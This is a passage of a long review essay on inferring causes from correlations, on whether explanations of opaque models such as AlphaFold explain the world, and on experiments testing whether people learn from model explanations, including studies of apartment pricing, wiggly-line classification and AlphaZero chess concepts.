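Methods for inferring causes do worse on more varied simulations. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems, some modelled on real processes such as the effect of wildfire smoke on health. A perfect set of arrows scored 1, and a set with none correct scored 0. From observations alone, the PC algorithm averaged 0.29, barely better than the 0.24 of a control that puts the variables in random order, although PC made fewer than half as many errors in total. The best method, a neural network called FoundCause, averaged 0.59.

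FoundCause was pretrained on many simulated systems, and Li and colleagues warn that such training may overlap with the test. Another pretrained network, CauScale, scored 0.41 on abstract systems but only 0.25, the same as the control, on systems modelled on real processes.

### Tests against real interventions

Geneticists can now run thousands of interventions at once, which allows a test on real data. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used records of about 325,000 human cells of two types. In most of the cells, experimenters had suppressed one gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and then measured the activity of the others. They suppressed 622 different genes in one cell type and 383 in the other.

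Nobody knows the true graph of how these genes affect one another. So when a method returned an arrow from gene A to gene B, Chevalley and colleagues checked whether suppressing A changed the activity of B in cells left out of the method's data. They also compared the arrows with databases of known interactions. Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that used only untouched cells, although methods that use interventions do better on simulated data. Methods based on causal theory also did no better than others.

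*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to improve on these results. The new entries outperformed the older causal methods, according to *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026). One of the top performers simply compared the average activity of each gene with and without the intervention. This is the usual way to read an experiment, and it can't show the effects of genes that nobody has suppressed.

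Sprengel and Velten tested six methods. With ten simulated genes and no measurement noise, the best two scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1. A version of Greedy Equivalence Search for intervention data scored 0.76, but only 0.30 in a harder simulation with 40 genes. One method failed to finish within 48 hours when there were more than 50 genes. They call performance on real data from melanoma cells "unreliable" and attribute this to noise and the difficulty of scaling up. It may help a little to add a model's predictions for interventions that nobody has carried out. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that methods from the contest missed fewer links when they were given such predictions.

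### The causal hierarchy theorem

The rungs of Pearl's ladder are association, intervention and counterfactuals. In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published a proof that, for almost every causal system, even complete knowledge of one rung leaves some questions on the next rung unanswered. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

An association between two variables does not determine what happens when someone intervenes on one of them. For example, two coins might always match because a machine reads the first and sets the second to match, or because it sets both from a hidden third coin. Either way, observers would see two heads half the time and two tails the other half. If someone forces the first coin to show heads, the second will always show heads if the machine copies the first coin, but only half the time if it sets both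 from the third.

Experiments also leave some causal questions unanswered. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a randomised trial survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have lived. The results are the same in both cases, but a patient who died on the drug would have survived without it only in the second case.

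The PC algorithm discovered from observations that the alarm makes the dog bark, but it also assumed faithfulness, so it does not contradict the theorem. The theorem rules out a general method that gets every causal answer from correlations without such assumptions, however much data or computing power it has. It does not rule out answering particular questions when researchers know part of the graph or the order of events, or can find natural experiments such as inherited genetic variants. For the million pairs, somebody would have to supply and defend such an assumption, and a display of the correlations alone would not provide or justify it.

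### Do indirect connections outnumber causes?

The theorem does not give the share of correlations that are causal. In *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, the essayist Gwern argues that this share is usually small and shrinks as networks grow. Two variables can be correlated because A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. A can cause B directly in only one way, while any of a great many other variables could be a common cause, so the three explanations are not equally likely, although people tend to assume they are. The number of pairs of variables also grows quickly, from 45 with 10 variables to 780 with 40, but Gwern admits to having no proof that the number of causal relationships grows more slowly.

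For example, in a simple family tree of causes, one variable influences two others, each of those influences two more, and so on. Every pair of variables correlates because they all share an ancestor, but a pair is causal only if one variable is an ancestor of the other.

| Variables | Correlated pairs | Causal pairs | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| 15 | 105 | 34 | 32% |
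| 1,023 | 522,753 | 8,194 | 1.6% |

The result depends on the shape of the network. In a single chain of any length, every correlated pair is causal. The strength of the correlations also matters, as Gwern recognises. If each arrow in the tree of 1,023 variables produces a correlation of 0.5, 80% of the pairs with a correlation of at least 0.25 are causal. But the 80% figure assumes that researchers have recorded every variable. If they recorded only the 512 variables in the last generation, they would find 130,816 correlated pairs, and none would be causal.

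The causal researcher Ilya Shpitser replied to Gwern with a more formal version of the argument. A causal influence must follow the arrows in a causal graph from A to B, but a correlation can also arise along a route that runs backwards from A to a common ancestor and then forwards to B. There are many more routes through common ancestors, though Shpitser knew of no exact count.

Comparisons with experiments are more informative about how often correlations mislead in practice. Gwern cites a 1987 study of a government jobs programme that compared estimates from observational data with the results of a randomised trial. For one part of the programme, none of the 12 estimates was reasonably close to the experimental result. For another part, 4 of 12 were. These results are discouraging, but two sets of estimates from one programme cannot establish how often correlations mislead in the health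 study.

### Agents that adapt to change

Other theorems suggest that some machines must learn causes to succeed. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent chooses optimally after every intervention in its environment from a large class, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph of the variables that affect its success. If its choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

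The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an insurer's agent sends a repair crew whenever an alarm sounds and the chance of a scorched ceiling is above 10%. In 10,000 evenings there are 20 alarms and 10 fires, so it sends a crew to every alarm. Someone then presses the test button on randomly chosen evenings. After 80 extra alarms, the chance of a scorched ceiling when an alarm sounds falls to 10 in 100, and an agent that understands the situation stops sending crews. An agent that thought noise scorches ceilings would keep sending them. An observer can repeat such trials with other variables to work out which causal relationships the agent's choices reflect.

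The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent has to adapt to interventions on all the relevant variables, and the best decision has to depend on the state of the environment. The original proof also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the variables that determine its success. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension to cases where they do.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. An agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of such goals must have learned to predict how its actions change its environment, and an observer can extract these predictions from its choices. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not have learned to make these predictions.

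These results are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent that performs well after interventions must have information about them, either from experience or from its designers. The system in the health study has only searched for correlations, and nobody has tested how it adapts. A system that passed such tests would be a much better source of candidate causes. People would still have to extract its causal model, and with 100,000 variables the resulting graph could be as hard to read as the original list.

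## Philosophical arguments: whether explaining a model explains the world

A large trained network can be as hard to understand as a causal graph of 100,000 variables. Someone who hopes to learn from such a network needs a description that is short enough to follow and true of the world as well as the network.

### Long models and short descriptions

AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein shapes, has 93 million parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training to improve its predictions. It learned them from about 170,000 protein structures determined in laboratories. Someone who read every parameter would still not know why any protein has the shape it does. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, writes that such a model is not a theory or explanation "in the conventional sense". He asks whether a simple set of principles for protein structure exists and whether AI could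 help people find it, both of which were open questions in 2023.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that some skills may have no short description. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for the board game Go, where any small set leaves out many others that would still improve a player's results. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be at least as hard to describe briefly. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no simpler fact implies these things. A network that recognizes objects as well as people do has to store a great deal of such information.

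They suggest that researchers study the training code instead, which can be less than 100 lines long. But Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that the learning process is opaque too. Its result depends on the random starting parameters, the training data, and feedback, in which each adjustment depends on the parameters that earlier adjustments produced. The code would also be the wrong thing to understand in the health study, because the same code could be used to train models that predict diabetes, earthquakes or film ratings.

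However, a network with many parameters can have a short description. Nielsen describes one that Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 such sums. The network first memorised its training examples, but after much longer training it also got new sums right. Nanda and Lieberum spent weeks examining it and found that it used rotations. To add x and y, it in effect turns a dial with 113 positions forward by x steps and then by y more, and finds how many steps back would return the dial to the start.

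In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the structure of any network that generalises to new cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that if it were false, mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, would be intractable. The adding network is weak evidence for the conjecture, because people had a short description of addition before anyone trained the network.

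A list of a million correlated pairs may or may not have a short description. If the pairs follow no pattern, the list almost certainly takes about 14 million bits to describe, or 1.7 million characters. But suppose nearly all of them come from 50 groups of 200 variables, and every pair within a group correlates. Naming the members of each group would then take only about 170,000 bits, roughly an eightieth as many. A researcher might recognise one group as measures of kidney function and another as signs of poverty, and 50 such labels would fit on a page.

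### Theorems about explanation length

Recent work has made the argument mathematical using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a program that imitates the model, and proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If a simpler program always matched the model, it would be a complete description of the model, so the model would be no more complex than that program. But the theorem does not show that the differences are common or important. An explanation might match the model for all 500,000 people in the health study and differ only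 for a combination of measurements that no living person has.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that also depends on how complex the world is. Apart from some small terms, it is:

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[L] ≥ E[C(Y|X)]

Here E means the average, X is the input, Y is the actual outcome, and Q(Y|X) is the probability the model gave to that outcome. The first term is the model's surprise, which is 1 bit if the probability was 1/2 and 10 bits if it was 1/1,024. L is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation, and C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that computes the outcome from the input. Someone with the explanation could calculate the model's probabilities and then specify the outcome using only about as many extra bits as the surprise. The explanation and the extra bits together describe the outcome, so they cannot be shorter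 than its shortest description.

If an outcome takes at least 1 million bits to describe and a good model has a surprise of only 200,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation of the model needs about 800,000 bits, or 100,000 characters. An accurate model of a complex enough environment therefore cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of the model's behaviour that matter for its use.

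The theorem matters most for long outputs such as texts and images. If the output is only whether one patient survives, C(Y|X) is at most a few bits, and the inequality sets almost no minimum length for the explanation. Random noise does not lengthen the explanation either. A million fair coin tosses are complex, but even the best model has a million bits of surprise, and its explanation can be "every toss is fair". Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can in practice calculate the complexity of a complicated environment, so it remains a hypothesis that real tasks are complex enough for the limit to matter.

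### What an explanation can leave out

Science relies on accounts that are shorter than what they describe. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a gas cylinder from its volume, its temperature and the amount of gas, without knowing where any molecule is. Lillicrap and Kording point out that this works because the particles are alike and interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique. The variables in the health study are more like brain cells, because we couldn't swap kidney function for income and expect the same results.

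*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that understanding consists of a mental model of how things depend on one another, and that brevity is a by-product. It compares Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical records to three laws, with a stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but only Kepler's laws show how the planets move. According to the paper, people prefer especially short accounts because they have to show others that they are competent and teach what they know. A system trained only to predict does not have to do either, so it tends towards what the paper calls "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to read.

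Kepler's laws are also slightly false, because they ignore the pull of the planets on one another. This hardly matters to someone looking for Mars in the night sky. But astronomers in 1846 could not ignore it, because they predicted the position of Neptune from small irregularities that its pull caused in the orbit of Uranus. Whether an omission is acceptable depends on the question. An explanation that matches a medical model for 99% of the people in the health study is wrong about 5,000 of them. A researcher can probably ignore these errors if they are scattered at random, but if all 5,000 people have the same rare disease, the explanation is useless for treating it.

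### AlphaFold as a theory of proteins

The astronomers who predicted Neptune knew the law of gravitation, from which they derived its position. Biologists who use AlphaFold's predictions have no comparable law of protein folding. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* presents this as a conflict between three plausible claims:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
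3. Scientific knowledge cannot be completely inaccessible to every human.

The paper drops the requirement that people have access to what a model contains. It argues that AlphaFold contains a principle of protein folding, which science as a social institution can know even though no scientist does. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* takes nearly the opposite view, that human understanding should remain a core goal of science even if AI systems can represent things that people cannot.

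The case for hidden knowledge is weakest where it assumes that AlphaFold has found a principle of folding. The paper sets aside whether the system has done this or relies on shortcuts. According to Nielsen, AlphaFold gets part of its information by comparing related proteins. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close together in the folded protein. Such correlations are excellent evidence about the final shape, but they cannot be part of the folding mechanism, because a protein folds without any information about its relatives.

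*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) calls AlphaFold an oracle, which gives correct answers without scientific understanding. The paper follows the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. A computer can help people gain this understanding as a "microscope" that reveals what experiments cannot, or as a source of inspiration. In one example, a simulation of ammonia under high pressure produced alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected dense NH₃. Chemists recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar process, and could then apply the idea to other materials without running the simulation.

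A computer could also understand something itself, though in 2022 Krenn and colleagues knew of no case. They propose that a system understands a theory if it can use the theory's consequences in a new context without exact calculation, or if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their test, the system teaches a student, and a referee questions both separately. The system passes if the referee cannot tell their explanations apart in quality. But the test does not check whether the explanations are true, so a system that taught a false theory well could also pass.

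### From the model to the world

Interpretability researchers put great effort into making explanations faithful. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect faithfulness would not turn an explanation of a model into an explanation of the world. They write the situation as f ← h* ← g*, where f is the phenomenon, h* is a model that approximates it, and g* is an explanation that approximates the model. Their argument has four steps:

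1. Researchers judge reliability by comparing the model's predictions with the phenomenon's outcomes.
2. They judge faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model.
3. Neither comparison uses any information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so both can come out perfectly even if the model works in a completely different way.
4. No combination of the two results can therefore justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

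Misleading correlations are easiest to detect when they disappear in new data. Oh and Jin cite networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from the markers that show left and right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The explanations accurately showed that the networks used these markers, but in the same format as they showed signs of disease. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

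Some failures would go undetected in every test on the available data. Suppose that sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table at every hospital that supplies data. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease would make identical predictions, so more data of the same kind could never distinguish them. An X-ray of one sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but somebody has to know enough about X-rays to think of trying this.

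Explaining a model can differ from explaining the world even if the model is right about every possible input. Suppose a clerk does the same sums as the network that adds by rotation, but uses ordinary addition and subtracts 113 whenever the total is 113 or more. The network would predict all the clerk's answers, but a faithful explanation of it would describe rotations, which the clerk doesn't use. Another network might work just as the clerk does. A researcher who had only the scores for reliability and faithfulness could not tell which of the two networks worked as the clerk does.

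Researchers can respond by building causal assumptions into the model, so that it must follow the known structure of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation might then describe the world, but only because the researchers supplied that knowledge. The model could still carry out each step in a way that doesn't match the phenomenon.

They conclude that an explanation of a reliable model can at most support a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could be caused, which researchers still have to test. It cannot by itself support a how-actually explanation, an account of how something is in fact caused. Suppose a network trained on the health study reliably predicts diabetes, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies heavily on one blood protein. That could help support the how-possibly claim that the protein may contribute to diabetes, but it could not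 by itself support the how-actually claim that the protein causes diabetes by damaging the pancreas. Even the weaker claim needs outside support, such as an established theory, a similar system whose workings people know, or a feasible experiment.

This argument is sound, but it also applies to theories that people devise. Any set of observations fits more than one theory, and scientists have always needed further evidence to choose between them. The gap also matters less when the question is only what an intervention would do. If a model had correctly predicted the results of many randomised drug trials, a doctor could reasonably use it to choose between similar drugs without knowing how the drugs work. The trials would provide the outside evidence that Oh and Jin require.

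### How much an opaque model can contribute

Oh and Jin take the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanations from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. She thinks that understanding is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and less by the model's opacity. With enough evidence, in her view, even an opaque model can help people understand the world. Sullivan compares neural networks to highly idealised scientific models, which can be useful without resembling their targets. Philosophers of idealisation disagree about what idealisations are, but according to Oh and Jin they agree that accuracy alone does not determine an idealisation's value.

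Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that real explanatory understanding requires an explanation of how something actually happens, and that Sullivan's "how-possibly" explanations, which show how it could happen, provide something weaker. This dispute is partly about what to call understanding. Sullivan, like Oh and Jin, holds that a model's value depends on evidence from outside the model.

Juan Durán defends reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. He and Nico Formanek first applied it to computer simulations. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but researchers can check the code, compare results with measurements, vary the assumptions, and consult experts. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* objects that such checks are impossible for AlphaFold's predictions of unknown structures. However, a regular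 competition called CASP tests a good sample of such predictions, because entrants predict structures that laboratories are still working out. AlphaFold2 placed roughly 87% of amino acids correctly in the hardest category in 2020, compared with 30% to 50% for typical winners in the 2010s. This result justifies some trust in its predictions for similar proteins, though Nielsen reports mixed results for mutated ones. Oh and Jin accept reliabilism for predictions but not for claims about mechanisms.

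Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, sees a conflict between prediction and mechanistic explanation. Models in cancer genomics tend to predict better with more variables, but a mechanistic explanation has to show how the parts of a system affect one another, and these interactions become harder to grasp as the number of parts grows. López-Rubio and Ratti had earlier concluded that biologists cannot get both the best predictions and full mechanistic explanations from the same model.

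The conflict depends partly on what the extra variables are. Several measurements of the same hormone can improve a prediction without adding anything to the mechanism. Ratti also emphasises that opacity does not prevent scientists from pursuing other goals. If a model sorts tumours into types, biologists can compare the types with clinical and laboratory measurements. He worries that relying on such models may lead biologists to value classification and prediction over the mechanisms they originally wanted to find.

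In *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, Buijsman (2023) is more hopeful about finding causes. Researchers can sometimes summarise part of a network as a few structural equations, which state how each variable depends on others. One team did this for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of judging whether a price was within a given range. Equations with at most two intermediate variables matched the model's behaviour in 85% of test cases. When the variables are physical quantities, such equations are also candidate causal models of the world.

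Buijsman expects many of these candidates to be wrong. For example, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Equations taken from this model would imply that asthma protects people. Patients with asthma did die less often under the hospitals' usual practice, but a doctor who sent them home for that reason could kill them.

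Buijsman recommends measuring causal effects with methods built for the purpose, such as double machine learning. Suppose researchers want to know how exercise affects blood pressure. They train one model to predict exercise from age, income and other confounders, and another to predict blood pressure from the same variables. They then compare the two models' errors. If people who exercise three hours a week more than predicted tend to have blood pressure six points lower than predicted, the estimated effect is a drop of two points per weekly hour of exercise. The method can account for complicated confounding, but the researchers must already have a causal graph to choose the variables.

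### What to do with one protein, or a million pairs

Durán's position supports immediate use of the network that relies on a blood protein to predict diabetes. A hospital could use the predictions to decide whom to screen without anyone reading any of the pairs, as long as it kept checking the predictions against later diagnoses. The predictions would not yet be a reason to develop a drug against the protein. Ratti's position also allows researchers to sort patients into types and check whether the types respond differently to existing treatments.

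Developing a drug would require the outside evidence that Sullivan, and Oh and Jin, emphasise. A specialist could review what biologists already know about one protein and then propose a trial, but reviewing a million pairs at an hour each would take 500 working years, and many pairs would have no earlier research to review. Buijsman's approach could help set priorities. Researchers could extract several candidate graphs and start with the interventions for which the graphs predict different results, since testing those would rule out the most candidates.

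Krenn and colleagues' standard is harder to meet. A biologist who understood the protein's role should be able to say roughly what would happen in people who lack it from birth, without running the network. Memorising a million pairs would not give anyone this ability, but learning fifty well-chosen groups might, if the biologist could use what the variables in a group have in common to predict something the study never measured.

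## Experiments on people: reading explanations and learning from models

Whether a biologist could learn fifty groups of variables and use them to predict something new depends as much on people as on models. Some researchers give people an explanation of a model and test whether they can predict its output or notice its mistakes. Others test whether people get better at the model's task, such as playing chess, after studying what the model has learned.

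### Seeing a model's formula

A common recommendation is to use a small model and show people how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone with a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. Some people were told that the model used only floor area and number of bathrooms, and others that it used all eight facts. Some also saw the formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, while the rest saw only the resulting price.

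The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who worked without a model. After practising on ten apartments, the participants with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The table shows average errors on the first ten of the twelve, all fairly ordinary apartments.

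| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, formula visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight variables, formula visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Two variables, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight variables, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the two-variable formula made the model much easier to simulate, but people who saw the eight-variable formula made the largest errors. Having any model improved people's own price estimates by about $94,000, but seeing the formula made no significant difference to those estimates. Participants would have done even better by copying the model's price every time.

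The last two apartments were chosen to make the model err. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to notice the error more easily. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

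In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from the visible formula disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had been distracting people from the odd apartments, and that guessing the model's price first had anchored them to it. So in the fourth experiment they removed the guessing step and showed some of the 800 participants a message that an apartment might be an outlier. People who saw the formula without the message again corrected the model less, but those who saw both corrected it about as much as everyone else.

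All the trap apartments had too many bathrooms and the participants were not property experts, so the harm may not extend to other kinds of mistake or to experts. The remedy also requires someone to know which cases are unusual. In the health study, software could flag a patient with a rare combination of recorded measurements, but not one who was unusual in a way that nobody recorded. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem, after a story about a model that predicts very well who will go to the cinema each week. Anyone who sees that a person has a leg in plaster should ignore the model's prediction for that person, because the model has no variable for broken legs.

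### How many variables people can combine

Even eight variables were too many for most people to use, although the apartment formula only required them to add up separate contributions. Variables are harder to handle when they interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the values of others. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure only in older patients who eat little salt.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and Nelson Cowan later argued that the number is closer to four. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked people with experience of interpreting data to read bar charts in which two to five variables interacted. Accuracy and speed fell markedly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. This limit applies to variables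 that people must consider together, and they can handle many more if they write things down or deal with the variables one at a time.

The health study contains about 4 quintillion sets of four variables. A system could search some of them for interactions, but an interaction among four variables is already near the limit of what a person can think through without help. Describing how four yes-or-no variables jointly affect an outcome takes 16 separate predictions, and describing it for ten variables takes 1,024.

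People get round the limit partly by chunking, or treating several items as one. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds. A master could put back far more of the pieces from memory than a beginner if the position came from a real game, but had little advantage if the pieces were scattered at random. Years of practice had taught the master to recognise common groups of pieces. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite experiments by Isaac Lage and others in which people found it harder to simulate sets of rules that were longer or contained more chunks. A label such as "kidney function" might therefore help someone who already knows what the kidneys do, but it gives anyone else another name to remember.

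Researchers can also choose variables that readers are likely to know. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, asked people to rate how understandable they found 19 facts about telephone customers and 24 medical measurements. For each data set, they trained one model on the five most informative variables and another on the five most understandable from a longer list of informative variables. The second model predicted nearly as well as the first. When participants saw explanations of both models side by side, they chose the more understandable variables more often than chance. When they rated the explanations separately, the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. Neither comparison tested whether participants could predict what the models would do.

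### Explanations that are partly wrong

In the apartment experiments, the formula described the model exactly. Explanations of opaque models are usually approximations, and readers cannot tell how accurate they are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such errors affect what people learn.

Baer and colleagues showed 200 people a series of wiggly lines and said that an AI sorted the lines into two classes. In each line, a stretch covering 15% of its length had either an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). Other random peaks and valleys made this stretch hard to find. A coloured highlight, imitating a feature attribution, marked the part of the line that supposedly mattered to the AI. In one group, the highlight covered exactly the right stretch. In the other three, it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in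 the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

| Correctness of the highlight | Average accuracy | Named the right rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not reported |
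| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two least correct explanations were almost useless, and nobody who saw them scored above 75%. The experiment was too small to show whether an 85% correct explanation is worse than a perfect one. Many people who saw perfect explanations still scored close to chance. The scores in that group formed two clusters, so most participants either learned to use the highlight or got very little from it. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the colours and did not mention the line.

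Some participants predicted well but could not explain why. In the group with perfect explanations, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, but only 12 of them named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. The other 11 were probably not just lucky, because a person who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to recognise the shape under the highlight without being able to put it into words. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that short written answers are an imperfect measure of what someone knows. Still, judging by forward simulation alone would count all 23 as understanding the AI, whereas asking for the rule would count about half.

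Earlier studies with real explanation methods were harder to interpret. According to Baer and colleagues, one study that used several sets of images found no clear link between how correct the explanations were and how well people predicted the model. But people can often recognise what is in a picture without an explanation, and the methods also differed in how complicated their explanations looked. The wiggly lines avoided both problems, but they were much simpler than anything a doctor or biologist would want to understand.

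### Ultra-strong machine learning

Being able to predict a model's outputs helps people supervise it, but a scientist would usually prefer to get better at the subject it models. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie classified machine learning partly by whether it helps people do this. Weak machine learning improves its own performance with data. Strong machine learning also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning must also teach people well enough that they perform better themselves.

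Researchers measure this by comparing two groups of people on new problems:

E = (average score after studying the machine's explanations) − (average score after studying examples alone)

If the first group scores 70% and the second 60%, E is 10 percentage points. A machine is ultra-strong only if E is above zero by more than chance could explain. The second group matters because people learn a good deal from examples, and without it researchers could attribute to the machine what people had taught themselves.

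*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems that passed this test by teaching people a rule about relationships, a winning strategy for a simple game, and a method of sorting lists. In the game and sorting studies, experts had written templates to turn the machine's programs into explanations, and each new topic needed new templates. Ai and colleagues tried to automate this step with large language models.

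The lesson was how to find a fault with as few tests as possible. Suppose an electrical circuit has eight gates and exactly one is broken. A test that narrows the fault down to half of the gates provides one bit of information, and three such tests always find the broken gate. A test that checks only one gate provides an average of 0.54 bits, because it will probably only rule that gate out. A program learned this strategy from five example circuits. Several language models then described the program in plain English. Three models graded the descriptions, including two that had helped write them.

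The trial included 144 people. Of these, 40 studied examples alone, 62 also received explanations written by the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by an expert. All of them then chose the best first test in 15 new problems, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three subjects. The AI judges had graded the language models' explanations higher than templates from the earlier studies, but the explanations did not help people more than examples alone did.

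The expert's explanations may have helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did best on their first problem, those with the expert's explanations scored significantly higher on circuits than the other two groups. Ai and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with three small groups and several ways of dividing them, one good result could easily be luck. They suggest that the expert's text worked better because it was brief and focused on the rule, while the language models' was well organised but long. Reading an explanation can take more effort than solving the problem without it, and the AI judges did not penalise length enough.

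DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the explanations, date from early 2025, so current models might teach better. But a developer could not find out whether they do by asking a language model to grade their explanations, because in this trial such grades were a poor guide to what people learned.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Participants in the circuit trial studied a strategy that people already knew. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, may use ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

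They treated a concept as a pattern in the network's internal activity, and searched for new ones as follows:

1. Find positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. The stronger version may know something there that the other has not yet learned.
2. Compare the network's activity along the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with its activity along sequences that it rejected. Look for the simplest pattern that is stronger at every step of the chosen sequence, or weaker at every step if the plan is to avoid something.
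3. Train an early version of AlphaZero on positions that show the pattern, and check whether it improves on other positions that show the same pattern.
4. Keep only patterns that are easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

The third step eliminated 97.6% of the patterns and the fourth eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in 1,000. Software did nearly all of this sorting. Most patterns inside the network were not worth teaching, either because they applied to only one position or because they didn't help a student.

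Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues did not name or describe the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

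An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

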